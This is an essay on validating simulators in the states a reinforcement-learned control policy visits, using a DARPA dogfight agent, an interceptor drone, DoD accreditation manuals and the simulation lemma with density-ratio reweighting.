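# Validating simulators in the states a learned control policy actually visits

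## Why a trained policy decides which part of a simulator matters

A simulator is a program that predicts, step by step, how a physical system such as an aircraft or a robot will behave. Engineers use simulators because real trials cost money and sometimes break things. They also use them to produce control software. A learning program trains in the simulator, and engineers then run the rule it learns, called a policy, on the real machine. How much to trust the policy depends partly on how closely the simulator matches the machine.

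The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines validation as determining how accurately a simulation represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. Verification checks only whether the program matches its developer's description and specifications, so a simulator can pass verification and still represent the real world inaccurately.

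Validation and accreditation both depend on a simulator's intended use. An engineer who uses a simulator to study landings chooses the conditions and can validate the simulator in them. A trained policy chooses its own actions, which determine the conditions in which the simulator needs to be accurate. Validation data usually come from flights planned or recorded beforehand, so they can show that a simulator is accurate in conditions the policy rarely encounters.

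### A simulated dogfight

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy that flies a simulated fighter against one opponent. Pope's team built it for a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The competition's simulator combined an open-source flight-dynamics program, JSBSim, with a model of the F-16.

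The state is the set of variables that determine what happens next. Here it includes the fighter's position, velocity and attitude, its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), its fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, velocity and attitude. Fifty times per simulated second, the policy maps what it observes of the state to an action, which consists of aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands. The system that Pope and colleagues built switches among three such policies, but together they work as a single policy.

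Reinforcement learning produces the policy by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. In the competition the reward came from damage, which a fighter inflicted whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone extending from the fighter's nose. The damage rate rose from zero at 3,000 feet to one unit per second at 500 feet. A fight lasted at most 300 seconds, and an aircraft that descended to 1,000 feet lost. Because an untrained policy almost never gets an opponent into such a narrow cone, Pope and colleagues added rewards for intermediate progress. Their agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five fights to none, all in simulation.

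The damage reward does not account for where the simulator is accurate, so training moves the policy towards whatever flying does the most damage. If that is slow, tight turning at a high angle of attack, the policy will fly that way whether or not anyone has compared the simulator with a real F-16 in such a turn.

### How the policy leaves the recorded flights

Suppose the validation data come from a test pilot who flew a planned series of level accelerations and steady turns. The policy starts in a state from one of those recordings, a moderate turn with the opponent ahead, and pulls a little harder than the pilot did. A fiftieth of a second later, the simulator returns a state still very close to the recording, with the nose slightly higher and the speed slightly lower. The policy then acts on this new state, again differently from the pilot, and the opponent reacts as well. After five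 seconds the loop has run 250 times, and the aircraft may be slow, steeply banked and close to a stall, in a state that no recorded flight contains.

In the notation that Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, use, the policy is $\pi$ and the transition function $P$ gives the probability of each next state. The loop is then

$$a_t = \pi(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

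Running a policy many times produces a distribution of states and actions, called the policy's visited states or occupancy and written $d_\pi$. This distribution depends on both the policy and the transition function. The simulator's transition function differs from the real world's, so the same policy has a different occupancy in the simulator than in real flight.

This is an old problem in control engineering. Ross and Bagnell (2012) illustrated it with a helicopter in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers fit a model to samples near a desired trajectory, for instance by recording an expert flying it, and the policy they then derive from the model enters regions where the model is inaccurate. If the model underestimates the cost of a poorly sampled region, optimization may even favor policies that enter it, which is a form of model exploitation.

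The textbook remedy is to design data-collection trajectories in advance so that they span all states and actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts this approach with learning systems, which collect data while optimising one task and usually leave much of the space unsampled. According to Ross and Bagnell, however, the guarantees for broad coverage assume that the real system belongs to the family of models under consideration, for example that a linear model could describe it exactly. A linear model is unlikely to describe a fighter aircraft near stall exactly.

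In practice, aircraft data don't cover everything either. The generic F-16 model in *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection* (2024) uses aerodynamic tables published in 1979, from wind-tunnel tests at speeds up to Mach 0.6. A program built on such tables can still return a number at Mach 0.8, but that number depends on how someone chose to extrapolate.

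### Three ways to compare the simulator with reality

Open-loop validation feeds recorded commands, such as the test pilot's stick and throttle inputs, to the simulator and compares the simulated flight with the real one. One-step error is the difference after a single time step from a true state, while rollout error is the difference over a long run in which each predicted state is the starting point for the next. The two errors can rank simulators in opposite orders, as Singh (2026) found for a walking robot in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*.

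In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko fitted an aerodynamic model of a small interceptor drone to one recorded flight and compared its output with ten seconds of measurements from another. The model followed the trend, but with sizeable residuals. The quality of the original fit ranged from 0.80 for lift to 0.11 for side force, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They judged this "good enough" to start training because they planned to vary the aircraft's parameters at random. That may well be sensible, but this comparison cannot confirm it, because the trained policy had not yet flown.

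In closed-loop validation, the policy fights in the simulator and then flies the real aircraft from the same starting conditions. The engineer compares who wins in each, how quickly, and at what speeds and angles. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) applies this method to robot arms, running the same policy in several simulated worlds and on the physical robot. The paper argues that a simulator can replay recordings faithfully and still be unfit for a policy, because a small error in the simulated state changes the policy's next action and eventually the outcome of the task.

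Research on self-driving cars makes the same distinction between policy tests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes open-loop tests as scoring a policy in the states an expert driver visited, and closed-loop tests as scoring it in the states its own actions lead to.

Closed-loop tests are hard to interpret and hard to run. If the fighter wins 80% of its fights both in the simulator and in the air, the simulator may still have too little drag and too little thrust, with the two errors cancelling. If the win rates differ, the difference alone doesn't show which part of the simulator is wrong. The planned encounter may also fail to happen. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term "closed-loop drift" for the way a scripted traffic encounter can fail to occur as planned once the car under test responds in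 its own way. Similarly, an air-combat test may call for the opponent to cross at 45 degrees, but the crossing may never occur if the policy turns early. Closed-loop tests also require permission to fly the policy on a real aircraft, and the validation is often meant to help obtain that permission.

Action-conditioned validation compares single transitions. Da and colleagues describe one part of the gap between simulation and reality as a divergence in next states: from the same state, under the same action, the two environments lead to different places. That suggests a direct test. Pick a state that the policy visits and the action it would choose there, then compare

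$$P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s, \pi(s)) \quad \text{with} \quad P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s, \pi(s)).$$

For the fighter, a pilot could bring the real aircraft into a slow turn at a high angle of attack, then hand over to a computer that applies the policy's commands for one second. The simulator starts from the same state and receives the same commands. This replay is much like open-loop validation, but the states and commands come from the policy's own flying, so an error can be traced to a known point in that flying. In practice, though, a pilot cannot reproduce a state exactly, and somebody has to decide which states are worth the flying time.

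### Unfamiliar manoeuvres, geometries and sensor readings

A state can lie outside the validation data because the aircraft is doing something new. Stalls are the standard case in civil aviation. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, flight simulators that had passed US qualification did not always reproduce the cues and loss of performance that pilots need to recognise and recover from a stall. In March 2016 it published new requirements for modelling high angles of attack. The interceptor drone's designers faced the same limit, so they tried to keep their policy from reaching an angle of attack of 25 degrees, which was near the highest in the flights used to fit the model. A less obvious gap was that their simulated episodes ended at the moment of interception, so training never covered what happens after a hit. In real flight the controller kept running after the drone had passed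 through a virtual target, and it turned aggressively to bring the target back into view.

The aircraft's own motion can be ordinary even when its position relative to the opponent is new. A simulator that computes each fighter's aerodynamics separately leaves out the opponent's wake, which matters only once the policy flies close behind the opponent. A policy's performance also depends on the angle of approach. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained mostly on tail chases, and in simulated tests the interception rate fell from 83.3% in a tail chase to 47.2% at a 45-degree approach, then recovered to 57.6% head-on. These figures measure the policy's performance inside the simulator and are not a direct measure of the simulator's accuracy. In real flight against a moving virtual target, the drone made a roughly sideways interception and a nearly head-on one, but eight attempts are too few to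 tell whether the weakness seen in simulation also occurs in real flight.

Sensor conditions are also part of the state. The dogfight simulator gave Pope and colleagues' agent the opponent's position and velocity without sensor noise. The interceptor had to estimate them from a single camera, using a filter that continually updated its estimate of the target's position from noisy detections. In two of the eight attempts, the drone steered away and the team aborted. The team thought the likely cause was a range estimate far beyond any the policy had encountered in training. Work on crewed-size aircraft has barely begun to address this problem. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the VISTA, an F-16 that AI software can fly in live engagements, did not integrate real-world sensors or non-cooperative adversaries. A validation report that covers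 only speed and altitude would not show any of these gaps.

### An invented example with two regions

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. The numbers are invented. Divide the fighter's states into region A, ordinary flight, and region B, hard manoeuvring near the stall. The simulator's one-step error, in some agreed unit, is 0.01 in A and 0.30 in B. The average error depends on how often each region comes up:

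| | Share in A | Share in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 98% | 2% | 0.016 |
| Dogfight policy | 60% | 40% | 0.126 |
| A more cautious policy | 95% | 5% | 0.025 |

The average error in the validation report is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.0158, and the average over the states the dogfight policy visits is 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.126. The second is about eight times the first, although every figure in the report is correct. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change the reported average.

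The average can also lead engineers to fix the wrong part of the simulator. If they remove all the error in A, the reported average falls by more than half, from 0.016 to 0.006, but the error the policy encounters falls only from 0.126 to 0.120. Halving the error in B instead would lower the reported average only to 0.013, but it would lower the error the policy encounters to 0.066.

Real cases are more complicated, mostly in ways that make the problem worse. With 1,000 validation samples, the 0.30 would be based on only 20 of them, and the policy might favour a part of B that none of the 20 covered. The 40% comes from running the policy in the simulator, which is wrong in B, so the real aircraft might spend more or less time there. Average error is also an imperfect measure of how much the errors matter, because a small altitude error near the ground could cause a crash, while a large error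 in a variable that hardly affects the fight may do no harm. The basic effect occurs even without these complications, and Ross and Bagnell proved a performance bound that loosens as the mismatch between sampled and visited states grows.

The cautious policy in the table flies in the same simulator but encounters a fifth as much of its error. In a real example from air combat, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one policy to get behind an enemy aircraft and another to evade by keeping a large distance, so validation evidence gathered for the second may have little bearing on the first. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) partly accounts for this by tying accreditation to a region of the operational envelope,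 the range of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. But two policies can share an envelope and spend their time in different parts of it. A claim that a simulator is accurate must therefore specify where and for which policy, because retraining the policy can change whether the claim holds even if the simulator stays the same.

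## What the Pentagon's simulation manual requires, and what it leaves open for learned policies

Paragraph 3.5.c of the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) prohibits anyone from accrediting a simulator until engineers have verified and validated it "in the intended domain or region of the operational envelope". For a learned policy, a lot depends on who defines that region and whether they first look at where the policy flies.

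The manual comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent office for weapons testing. It covers simulators whose results replace live data in an operational or live-fire evaluation. For example, if testers need 500 dogfights to evaluate a policy but can afford to fly only 20, they simulate the other 480. The manual calls these simulations "runs for record", and the simulator normally needs accreditation before they begin.

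This manual does not cover a simulator used only to train the policy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) still does, because it applies to any simulation that supports the department's processes, products or decisions. It requires accreditation for a "specific intended use", which it defines as a detailed statement of the problems the user wants to address, how the user will apply the simulator, and what kind of output it produces. The definition does not mention how the system inside the simulator behaves. The same simulator may also be used to both train and test the policy, in which case testers evaluate the policy where it learned to score well.

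### Who draws the region

Under Manual 5000.102, the program manager, who runs the acquisition, sets up a working group that outlines the scenarios and conditions to simulate and identifies the live data needed. The operational test agency, a military test organisation separate from the program office, writes the accreditation plan, which states how much uncertainty the agency will accept, and decides whether to accredit the simulator. The simulator's manager is responsible for the validation plan. For programs on a special oversight list, the Director approves the overall simulation strategy and reviews the validation plans.

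A validation plan names the factors (the conditions that testers will vary in both the simulator and the live trials) and gives the range of each. It also lists the test points and the variables on which testers will compare the simulator with reality, and describes how much of the simulator's planned envelope the live data will cover. The plan must also describe any condition that will stay fixed but could strongly influence the results.

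Under paragraph 4.4.a, the requirements of the evaluation generally dictate the test points. The region tested therefore depends on the questions the evaluators want to answer and the factors people choose to represent them. The procedure doesn't require anyone to run the policy and record which states it visits.

This is harder because the test agency writes the accreditation plan at the beginning, when the policy may not exist yet or may be several rounds of training away from its final form. The region can still change after that, since teams are expected to keep updating their plans and simulators throughout the acquisition. But the manual describes updates based on new live data and upcoming acquisition decisions, and does not list retraining the policy as a reason to update.

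### What an evenly spread test design covers

The Department of Defense's manual requires programs to decide which data to collect using experimental design techniques, for example space-filling designs. A space-filling design spreads test points as evenly as possible through the space of factors, so that no large region goes untested. One common type, the Latin hypercube, divides each factor into as many levels as there are test points and uses each level exactly once.

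A hypothetical test design for a fighter uses eight test points to cover three factors: speed, altitude and range. Testing every combination of eight values for each factor would take 512 tests.

| Test point | Speed (knots) | Altitude (feet) | Range to opponent (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 350 | 24,000 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
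| 5 | 450 | 18,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 500 | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 550 | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| 8 | 600 | 22,000 | 4,000 |

The design covers the test conditions well for only eight flights. Each speed, altitude and range occurs once, and every combination of low or high speed, low or high altitude, and short or long range contains exactly one flight.

Suppose the policy is rewarded for damage at short range, like the one in the simulated dogfights, and spends 70% of its time at 250 to 350 knots, no higher than 16,000 feet and within 3,000 feet of the opponent. That region contains 36 of the 512 combinations, or 7%. None of the eight test points falls in it. Point 2 is too high and point 4 is too fast. An evenly spread design with 64 points would put only four or five there, so about 7% of the test points would cover the conditions in which the policy spends most of its time.

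A program could fix that by adding points in the corner, once somebody knows that the policy goes there. Variables missing from the list of factors are harder to deal with. Take two flights at 300 knots and 12,000 feet, each with the opponent 2,000 feet away. In one, the aircraft flies straight and level behind the opponent. In the other, it is in a hard turn at an angle of attack of 25 degrees, with the opponent off to one side. Both flights have the same values for all three factors, so flying the easy one would complete the test point. Adding angle of attack, sideslip, bank angle and the opponent's bearing would make seven factors. With eight levels each, there are about 2.1 million combinations, many of which no aircraft could hold long enough to measure.

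The order of events can matter as well. When a wing pitches up quickly, the air stays attached to it longer than when it pitches up slowly, so lift can differ at the same angle of attack. A policy that issues 50 commands a second can produce rapid sequences that a test pilot flying steady turns never would. Testers could make pitch rate a factor, but they would first have to suspect that it matters.

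Evenly spaced validation points are still a sensible start. When nobody knows where a policy will go, they leave no large region of the chosen factors unexamined, and they stay useful if retraining sends the policy somewhere else. They also don't depend on the simulator's prediction of where the policy will fly, which may be wrong. But on their own they provide weak evidence about any particular policy. A coverage measure would show how far the validation data fall short of covering the states that policy visits.

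### How many tests are enough

The manual separates the right data from enough data. For the amount, it calls for a statistical analysis before the tests, such as a power analysis, which estimates the smallest sample that can reliably detect an effect of a given size. Suppose testers want to detect an average difference between simulator and reality of half a standard deviation. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The usual approximation gives

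$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 31.4,$$

so they need 32 tests.

Those 32 tests are enough to check the average difference over the whole design. As in the earlier two-region example, a difference confined to the policy's corner would barely show in that average. To check the corner with the same power, testers need 32 tests inside it, which means about 455 in total if they keep spreading them evenly. The number depends on which region testers average over, and the manual leaves that choice to the people who write the plan.

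### Keeping fitting data out of validation

Paragraph 4.1.d of the manual bars engineers from validating a simulator with data they used to create, fit or train it. A model with enough adjustable parameters can closely reproduce the data it was fitted to, including measurement noise, so agreement with those data proves little. The interceptor drone's designers followed the same principle by checking their model against a separate flight.

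The rule guards against overfitting but not against testing in the wrong region. Suppose engineers record 100 planned flights, fit the simulator to 80 of them and hold back 20 at random for validation. The 20 satisfy the rule, but they contain the same mix of manoeuvres as the other 80. A low error on them shows that the simulator is accurate for that mix, but gives little evidence that it is accurate for a policy that flies differently.

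For a learned policy, the rule also increases the number of real flights needed. The manual requires a feedback loop in which testers predict a result with the simulator, run the live test and then refine the simulator. Suppose the policy flies ten real engagements and the simulator turns out to overstate how tightly the aircraft can turn. If engineers use all ten flights to correct it, they have none left to validate the corrected version. They can use five for correction and five for validation, but both the correction and the check will be weaker. If they then retrain the policy in the corrected simulator, it may visit states that the old policy didn't. The five validation flights would still be legitimate under the rule, even though the old policy flew them.

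### Limits on extrapolation

Paragraph 4.4.b of the manual directs planners to collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation. Where there are no live data for a quantitative comparison, a program can use sensitivity analysis, comparison with a higher-fidelity model or expert review, but it must discuss the simulator's results there alongside their limitations. In some cases, the lack of live data may prevent accreditation for that part of the operational space. Engineers can also validate each part of a model and the connections between the parts, or use physical laws to carry results from one area to another, if they understand the limitations and quantify the uncertainty.

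These limits are strict enough to stop a bad accreditation if somebody notices the extrapolation, which depends on which factors the plan includes. A policy flying at 300 knots and 12,000 feet, 2,000 feet from its opponent, is inside all three ranges in the table, so the simulator appears to be interpolating. But if no live flight exceeded an angle of attack of 15 degrees and the policy flies at 25, the simulator is extrapolating in a variable that the plan omits. A careful engineer could record this in the required description of influential conditions that testers will not vary.

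Physical laws help engineers extend test data to some flight conditions more than others. At subsonic speeds and angles of attack well below the stall, lift at a fixed angle is roughly proportional to air density and the square of speed, so a measurement at one altitude can support a prediction at another. Engineers have no comparably simple law for lift beyond the stall, where a policy that makes hard turns may take the aircraft.

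### Reading visited states into the existing text

The manual arguably covers all this already. The strongest support is in paragraph 4.4.a, which requires live data for validation to be "directly comparable to runs for record". When the policy flies the runs for record, the simulator logs every state the policy visits. If those states come from simulated fights at 300 knots near the stall, live data from steady turns at 500 knots are hardly comparable.

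A test agency could also define the intended use as evaluating version 12 of a named policy in one-on-one fights. The "intended region" would then naturally be wherever version 12 flies. The manual lets testers use variables measured at particular times during a run, so they can compare how a fight unfolds as well as who wins it. Accreditation has to come before the runs for record, but engineers can run the policy in the simulator earlier to find out where it goes.

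This reading is sound, but an agency can satisfy the same words with much less. It could start a live fight and a simulated one at the same speed, altitude and range, compare the winners, and call the conditions matched. The paragraph also calls for data "spanning as much of the operational space as possible", which favours breadth over concentration on the states one policy visits. The text therefore gives an agency good grounds for demanding evidence from those states, but the agency can still accredit the simulator without it and break no rule.

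### The manual on AI systems and the guidebook on autonomy

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the same office issued on the same day for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, does not close this gap. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. Manual 5000.102 has no such exclusion, because its scope depends on what testers use the simulator for. A simulator that produces results for record about a reinforcement-learned policy therefore still needs accreditation, but the additional AI rules in Manual 5000.101 don't apply to that policy.

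Even if they did, those rules would help only partly. For simulators, Manual 5000.101 refers programs back to Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102. The closest it comes to addressing visited states is to suggest measuring how well a test dataset represents the actual operational environment. That works for a program that identifies vehicles in photographs, because testers can describe the likely photographs in advance, but they cannot describe the states a control policy will visit without running it. Test plans must also state when and how often developers retrain a model, and identify the testing and validation that retraining then requires. This provision would be worth extending to learned control policies.

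The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice for earlier, developmental testing and does not exclude reinforcement learning. It defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system, and its examples are mostly external: weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and teammates. Together these can produce billions or trillions of combinations. The guidebook calls this the "state space" in simulation, but its definition of coverage doesn't weight conditions by how often a policy causes them.

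To deal with those numbers, the guidebook recommends running large batches of fast simulations, then a few accurate and expensive tests. If the results disagree, engineers look for the flaw in the simulation models, fix it and test again. The guidebook also recommends a boundary search, in which software looks for conditions where the model's output changes rapidly and marks them as candidates for real-world validation. This comes closer to what a learned policy needs, because when the policy runs in those simulations, its behavior affects which conditions the search marks.

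But a boundary search finds where small changes in conditions change the outcome, and a policy may spend most of its time elsewhere. Suppose a simulator gives the aircraft too much thrust at low speed, so the policy wins nearly every slow fight. The outcome hardly changes across that region, so the search finds no boundary there. The guidebook also advises teams to drop conditions where they already know the system will easily succeed, because such tests yield little useful evidence. A team following this advice could skip the region where the simulator's error produces the wins. The guidebook warns that a boundary search needs sufficiently representative models, but validation is supposed to establish whether the simulator is representative in the first place.

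### The rules in 2026

Neither manual appears to have changed. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, includes changes to other manuals as late as 10 July 2026. It still dates both 5000.101 and 5000.102 to 9 December 2024 and lists no changes to either, so the exclusion of reinforcement learning still stood as of 10 July 2026.

The evidence on whether Instruction 5000.61 has been amended is weaker. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no amendment through its latest entry, in April 2026. But the log covers only major updates and omits the instruction's reissue in September 2024, so it could also omit an amendment.

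GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that the department revise its test policies to require iterative testing, including the use of digital twins, and earlier involvement of testers. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. More rounds of testing would give a program more chances to redraw its validation region after retraining a policy, provided that someone checks which states the new version visits in flight.

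That check may depend on the Director's office, which reviews validation plans for programs it oversees. If its reviewers don't ask which states a policy visits, no written rule requires anyone else to. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports cuts to the office. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, while critics warn they could lead to costly mistakes.

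## Measuring how well validation data cover the states a policy visits

A reviewer can find out which states a policy visits by running it in the simulator and logging every step. It is harder to judge what can be learned about those states from the validation data. Engineers should average the simulator's errors over the visited states because of the simulation lemma, a result from reinforcement-learning theory. Coverage measures then show how much evidence the validation data provide about those states.

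### From one-step errors to an error in the score

The lemma compares a policy's value in reality with its value in the simulator. The value $V$ is the expected total of discounted rewards. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count less. If the reward at each time step is between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then $V$ cannot exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

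For the one-step error, the lemma uses the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions of the next state:

$$\mathrm{TV}(s,a) = \tfrac12 \sum_{s'} \left| P_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a) - P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a) \right|.$$

This is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 when the two distributions don't overlap.

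*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces the lemma to papers from 1999 to 2003. The proof below follows *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026).

Put the real aircraft and the simulated one in the same state $s$ and let the policy act. Both earn the same immediate reward, so their values can differ only through what comes next:

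$$V_{\text{real}}(s) - V_{\text{sim}}(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{\text{real}}} V_{\text{real}}(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{\text{sim}}} V_{\text{sim}}(s') \Big].$$

Now imagine a hybrid flight that makes this one transition in reality and continues in the simulator. From the next step on, its expected value is $\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{\text{real}}} V_{\text{sim}}(s')$. Adding and subtracting that quantity splits the bracket into two parts:

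$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{\text{real}}}\big[ V_{\text{real}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s') \big] + g(s,a), \qquad g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{\text{real}}} V_{\text{sim}}(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{\text{sim}}} V_{\text{sim}}(s').$$

The term $g$ is the effect of a single wrong transition. The rest is the original difference again, one step later, in a state that the real aircraft has reached. Splitting it in the same way produces another $g$, and so on for the whole flight. The total is a discounted sum of $g$ over the states the policy really visits:

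$$V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d_\pi}\big[ g(s,a) \big].$$

Here $d_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy, with later visits discounted and the total scaled to 1.

The last step puts a limit on $g$. Every simulated value lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If the simulator misplaces 5% of the probability, the expected value can move by at most 5% of that range. Therefore

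$$\left| V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}} \right| \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d_\pi}\big[ \mathrm{TV}(s,a) \big].$$

### Real visits or simulated visits

The proof also works with the roles of the simulator and reality swapped. If the hybrid flight makes its one transition in the simulator and continues in reality, the sum runs over the states the policy visits in the simulator, and the bound has the same form. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma this way, with a constant twice as large. This version is convenient because simulated visits are available before the policy flies in reality.

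Measuring a simulator's errors in the states a policy visits in simulation requires real transitions from those states, and the real system may be unable to reach some of them. For example, if an aircraft simulator gives the aircraft too much thrust, the policy may hold a tight turn at a speed the real aircraft cannot sustain, so no flight test can provide the data for comparison.

The states a policy visits in simulation can quickly diverge from those it visits on the real system. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that if the one-step error is at most $\delta$ in every state, the real and simulated distributions still overlap by at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 50 steps a second, the guaranteed overlap is 61% after one second and 8% after five. This is the worst case, and the overlap may well be larger for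 a policy that keeps correcting its course, but the lemma alone doesn't guarantee that.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error in a predicted reward into response error and state-displacement error. Response error is the simulator's error in the reward for the states the real system occupies. State-displacement error arises because the simulator has moved to different states than the real system. In a dogfight where the simulator and the real system have the same damage rule, the response error is zero and all of the error comes from displacement.

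Good coverage of the states a policy visits in simulation is weak evidence of good coverage of the states it visits in reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for learning. They construct a simulator and two possible real worlds, all with similar one-step dynamics, and an exploration policy that covers every feature the simulator uses. Running that policy in reality does not produce the data needed to tell the two real worlds apart, however long it runs.

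### Why the bound gives no usable number

Suppose the errors in the earlier two-region example are total variation distances, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, so no value can exceed 100. The bound on the gap is the average error multiplied by $0.99/0.01^2 = 9{,}900$. With the validation report's average error, 0.0158, the bound is about 156, which is more than the largest possible value. With 0.126, the average over the states the dogfight policy visits, it is about 1,247. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 would require an average error of about 0.001, a tenth of the error in the region that the simulator models well.

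The bound is looser for longer fights. At 50 steps a second, a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of only about two seconds, while a fight in the DARPA competition could last 300 seconds, or 15,000 steps. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that, without discounting, the best policy in the simulator falls short of the best real policy by at most $2H^2\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the one-step error in every state. For 15,000 steps, this bound is below the maximum possible score only if $\varepsilon$ is less than 1 in 30,000.

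Part of the problem is loose accounting. As Lobel and Parr point out, the usual proof lets the simulator misplace the same share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They replace the bound with one that is exactly tight. With correct rewards between 0 and 1 and a one-step error of at most $\delta$ in every state, it is

$$\left| V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}} \right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

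In the example, this bound can never exceed 100, the largest possible score. But it requires an upper limit on the error that holds in every state, and the error near the stall is 0.30, which gives a bound of 96.7. Even if the error were 0.01 in every state, the bound would be 49.7, about half the largest possible score.

Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight with an example of two worlds. In one, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other is the same, except that each step has a small chance of leading to a state that gives no reward forever. A crash or a shoot-down works in much the same way, so a small one-step error can ruin a prediction. A smaller bound would need extra assumptions about what kind of errors the simulator makes.

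Total variation can also penalise small errors in continuous quantities as heavily as large ones. If a deterministic simulator predicts 300.0 knots and the aircraft reaches 300.1, the distance is 1, the same as if it had predicted 500. Dann and colleagues suggest the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound then depends on how steeply the policy's value changes between neighbouring states. This rate of change must be estimated, and it can be very high for an aircraft close to the ground.

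The lemma is still useful because it weights each error by how often the policy visits the state where the error occurs, so errors in states the policy never visits get zero weight.

### Reweighting the validation errors

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the validation data. The density ratio is

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

or how much more often the policy visits a state and action than the validation data sample it. Multiplying each validation error $e$ by its ratio turns an average over the validation data into an average over the policy's visits:

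$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w\,e].$$

In the two-region example, the dogfight policy spends 60% of its time in ordinary flight, which makes up 98% of the validation data, so the ratio there is 0.60/0.98 ≈ 0.61. Near the stall, the ratio is 0.40/0.02 = 20. The reweighted average is 0.98 × 0.61 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 20 × 0.30 ≈ 0.126. An engineer could compute it from the existing validation data without another flight.

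An unweighted average error can be misleading. Dann and colleagues compared two ways of training a simulator on five standard simulated control tasks. On the pendulum task, their method had a higher average error over all states than the other method (0.076 versus 0.055), but a lower error in the region with the most difficult dynamics (0.081 versus 0.178). Someone choosing by average error would have picked the simulator with more than twice the error in that region. Whether that choice is wrong depends on how much time the policy spends there, which the density ratio indicates.

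The largest ratio over all states and actions is the concentrability coefficient, here 20. The average error over the policy's visits is therefore at most 20 times the average in the validation report. This conservative bound is 0.316, which is useless here because it exceeds the error in either region. The coefficient is more useful as a warning that data are missing, because it is infinite if the policy visits a state that the validation data never sample. Reweighting the existing data cannot make up for the missing samples, and Dann and colleagues call the guarantee "void" in that case. Similarly, Steier (2026) reports in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when learning from a fixed dataset with an infinite coefficient, no amount of data ensures an improved policy without further assumptions.

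*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes the coefficient for one policy from the coefficient for all possible policies. A policy that spent all its time near the stall would have a ratio of 1/0.02 = 50, so the coefficient for validation data meant to serve any policy is 50. Accrediting a simulator for a named policy can therefore require much less data than accrediting it without naming one.

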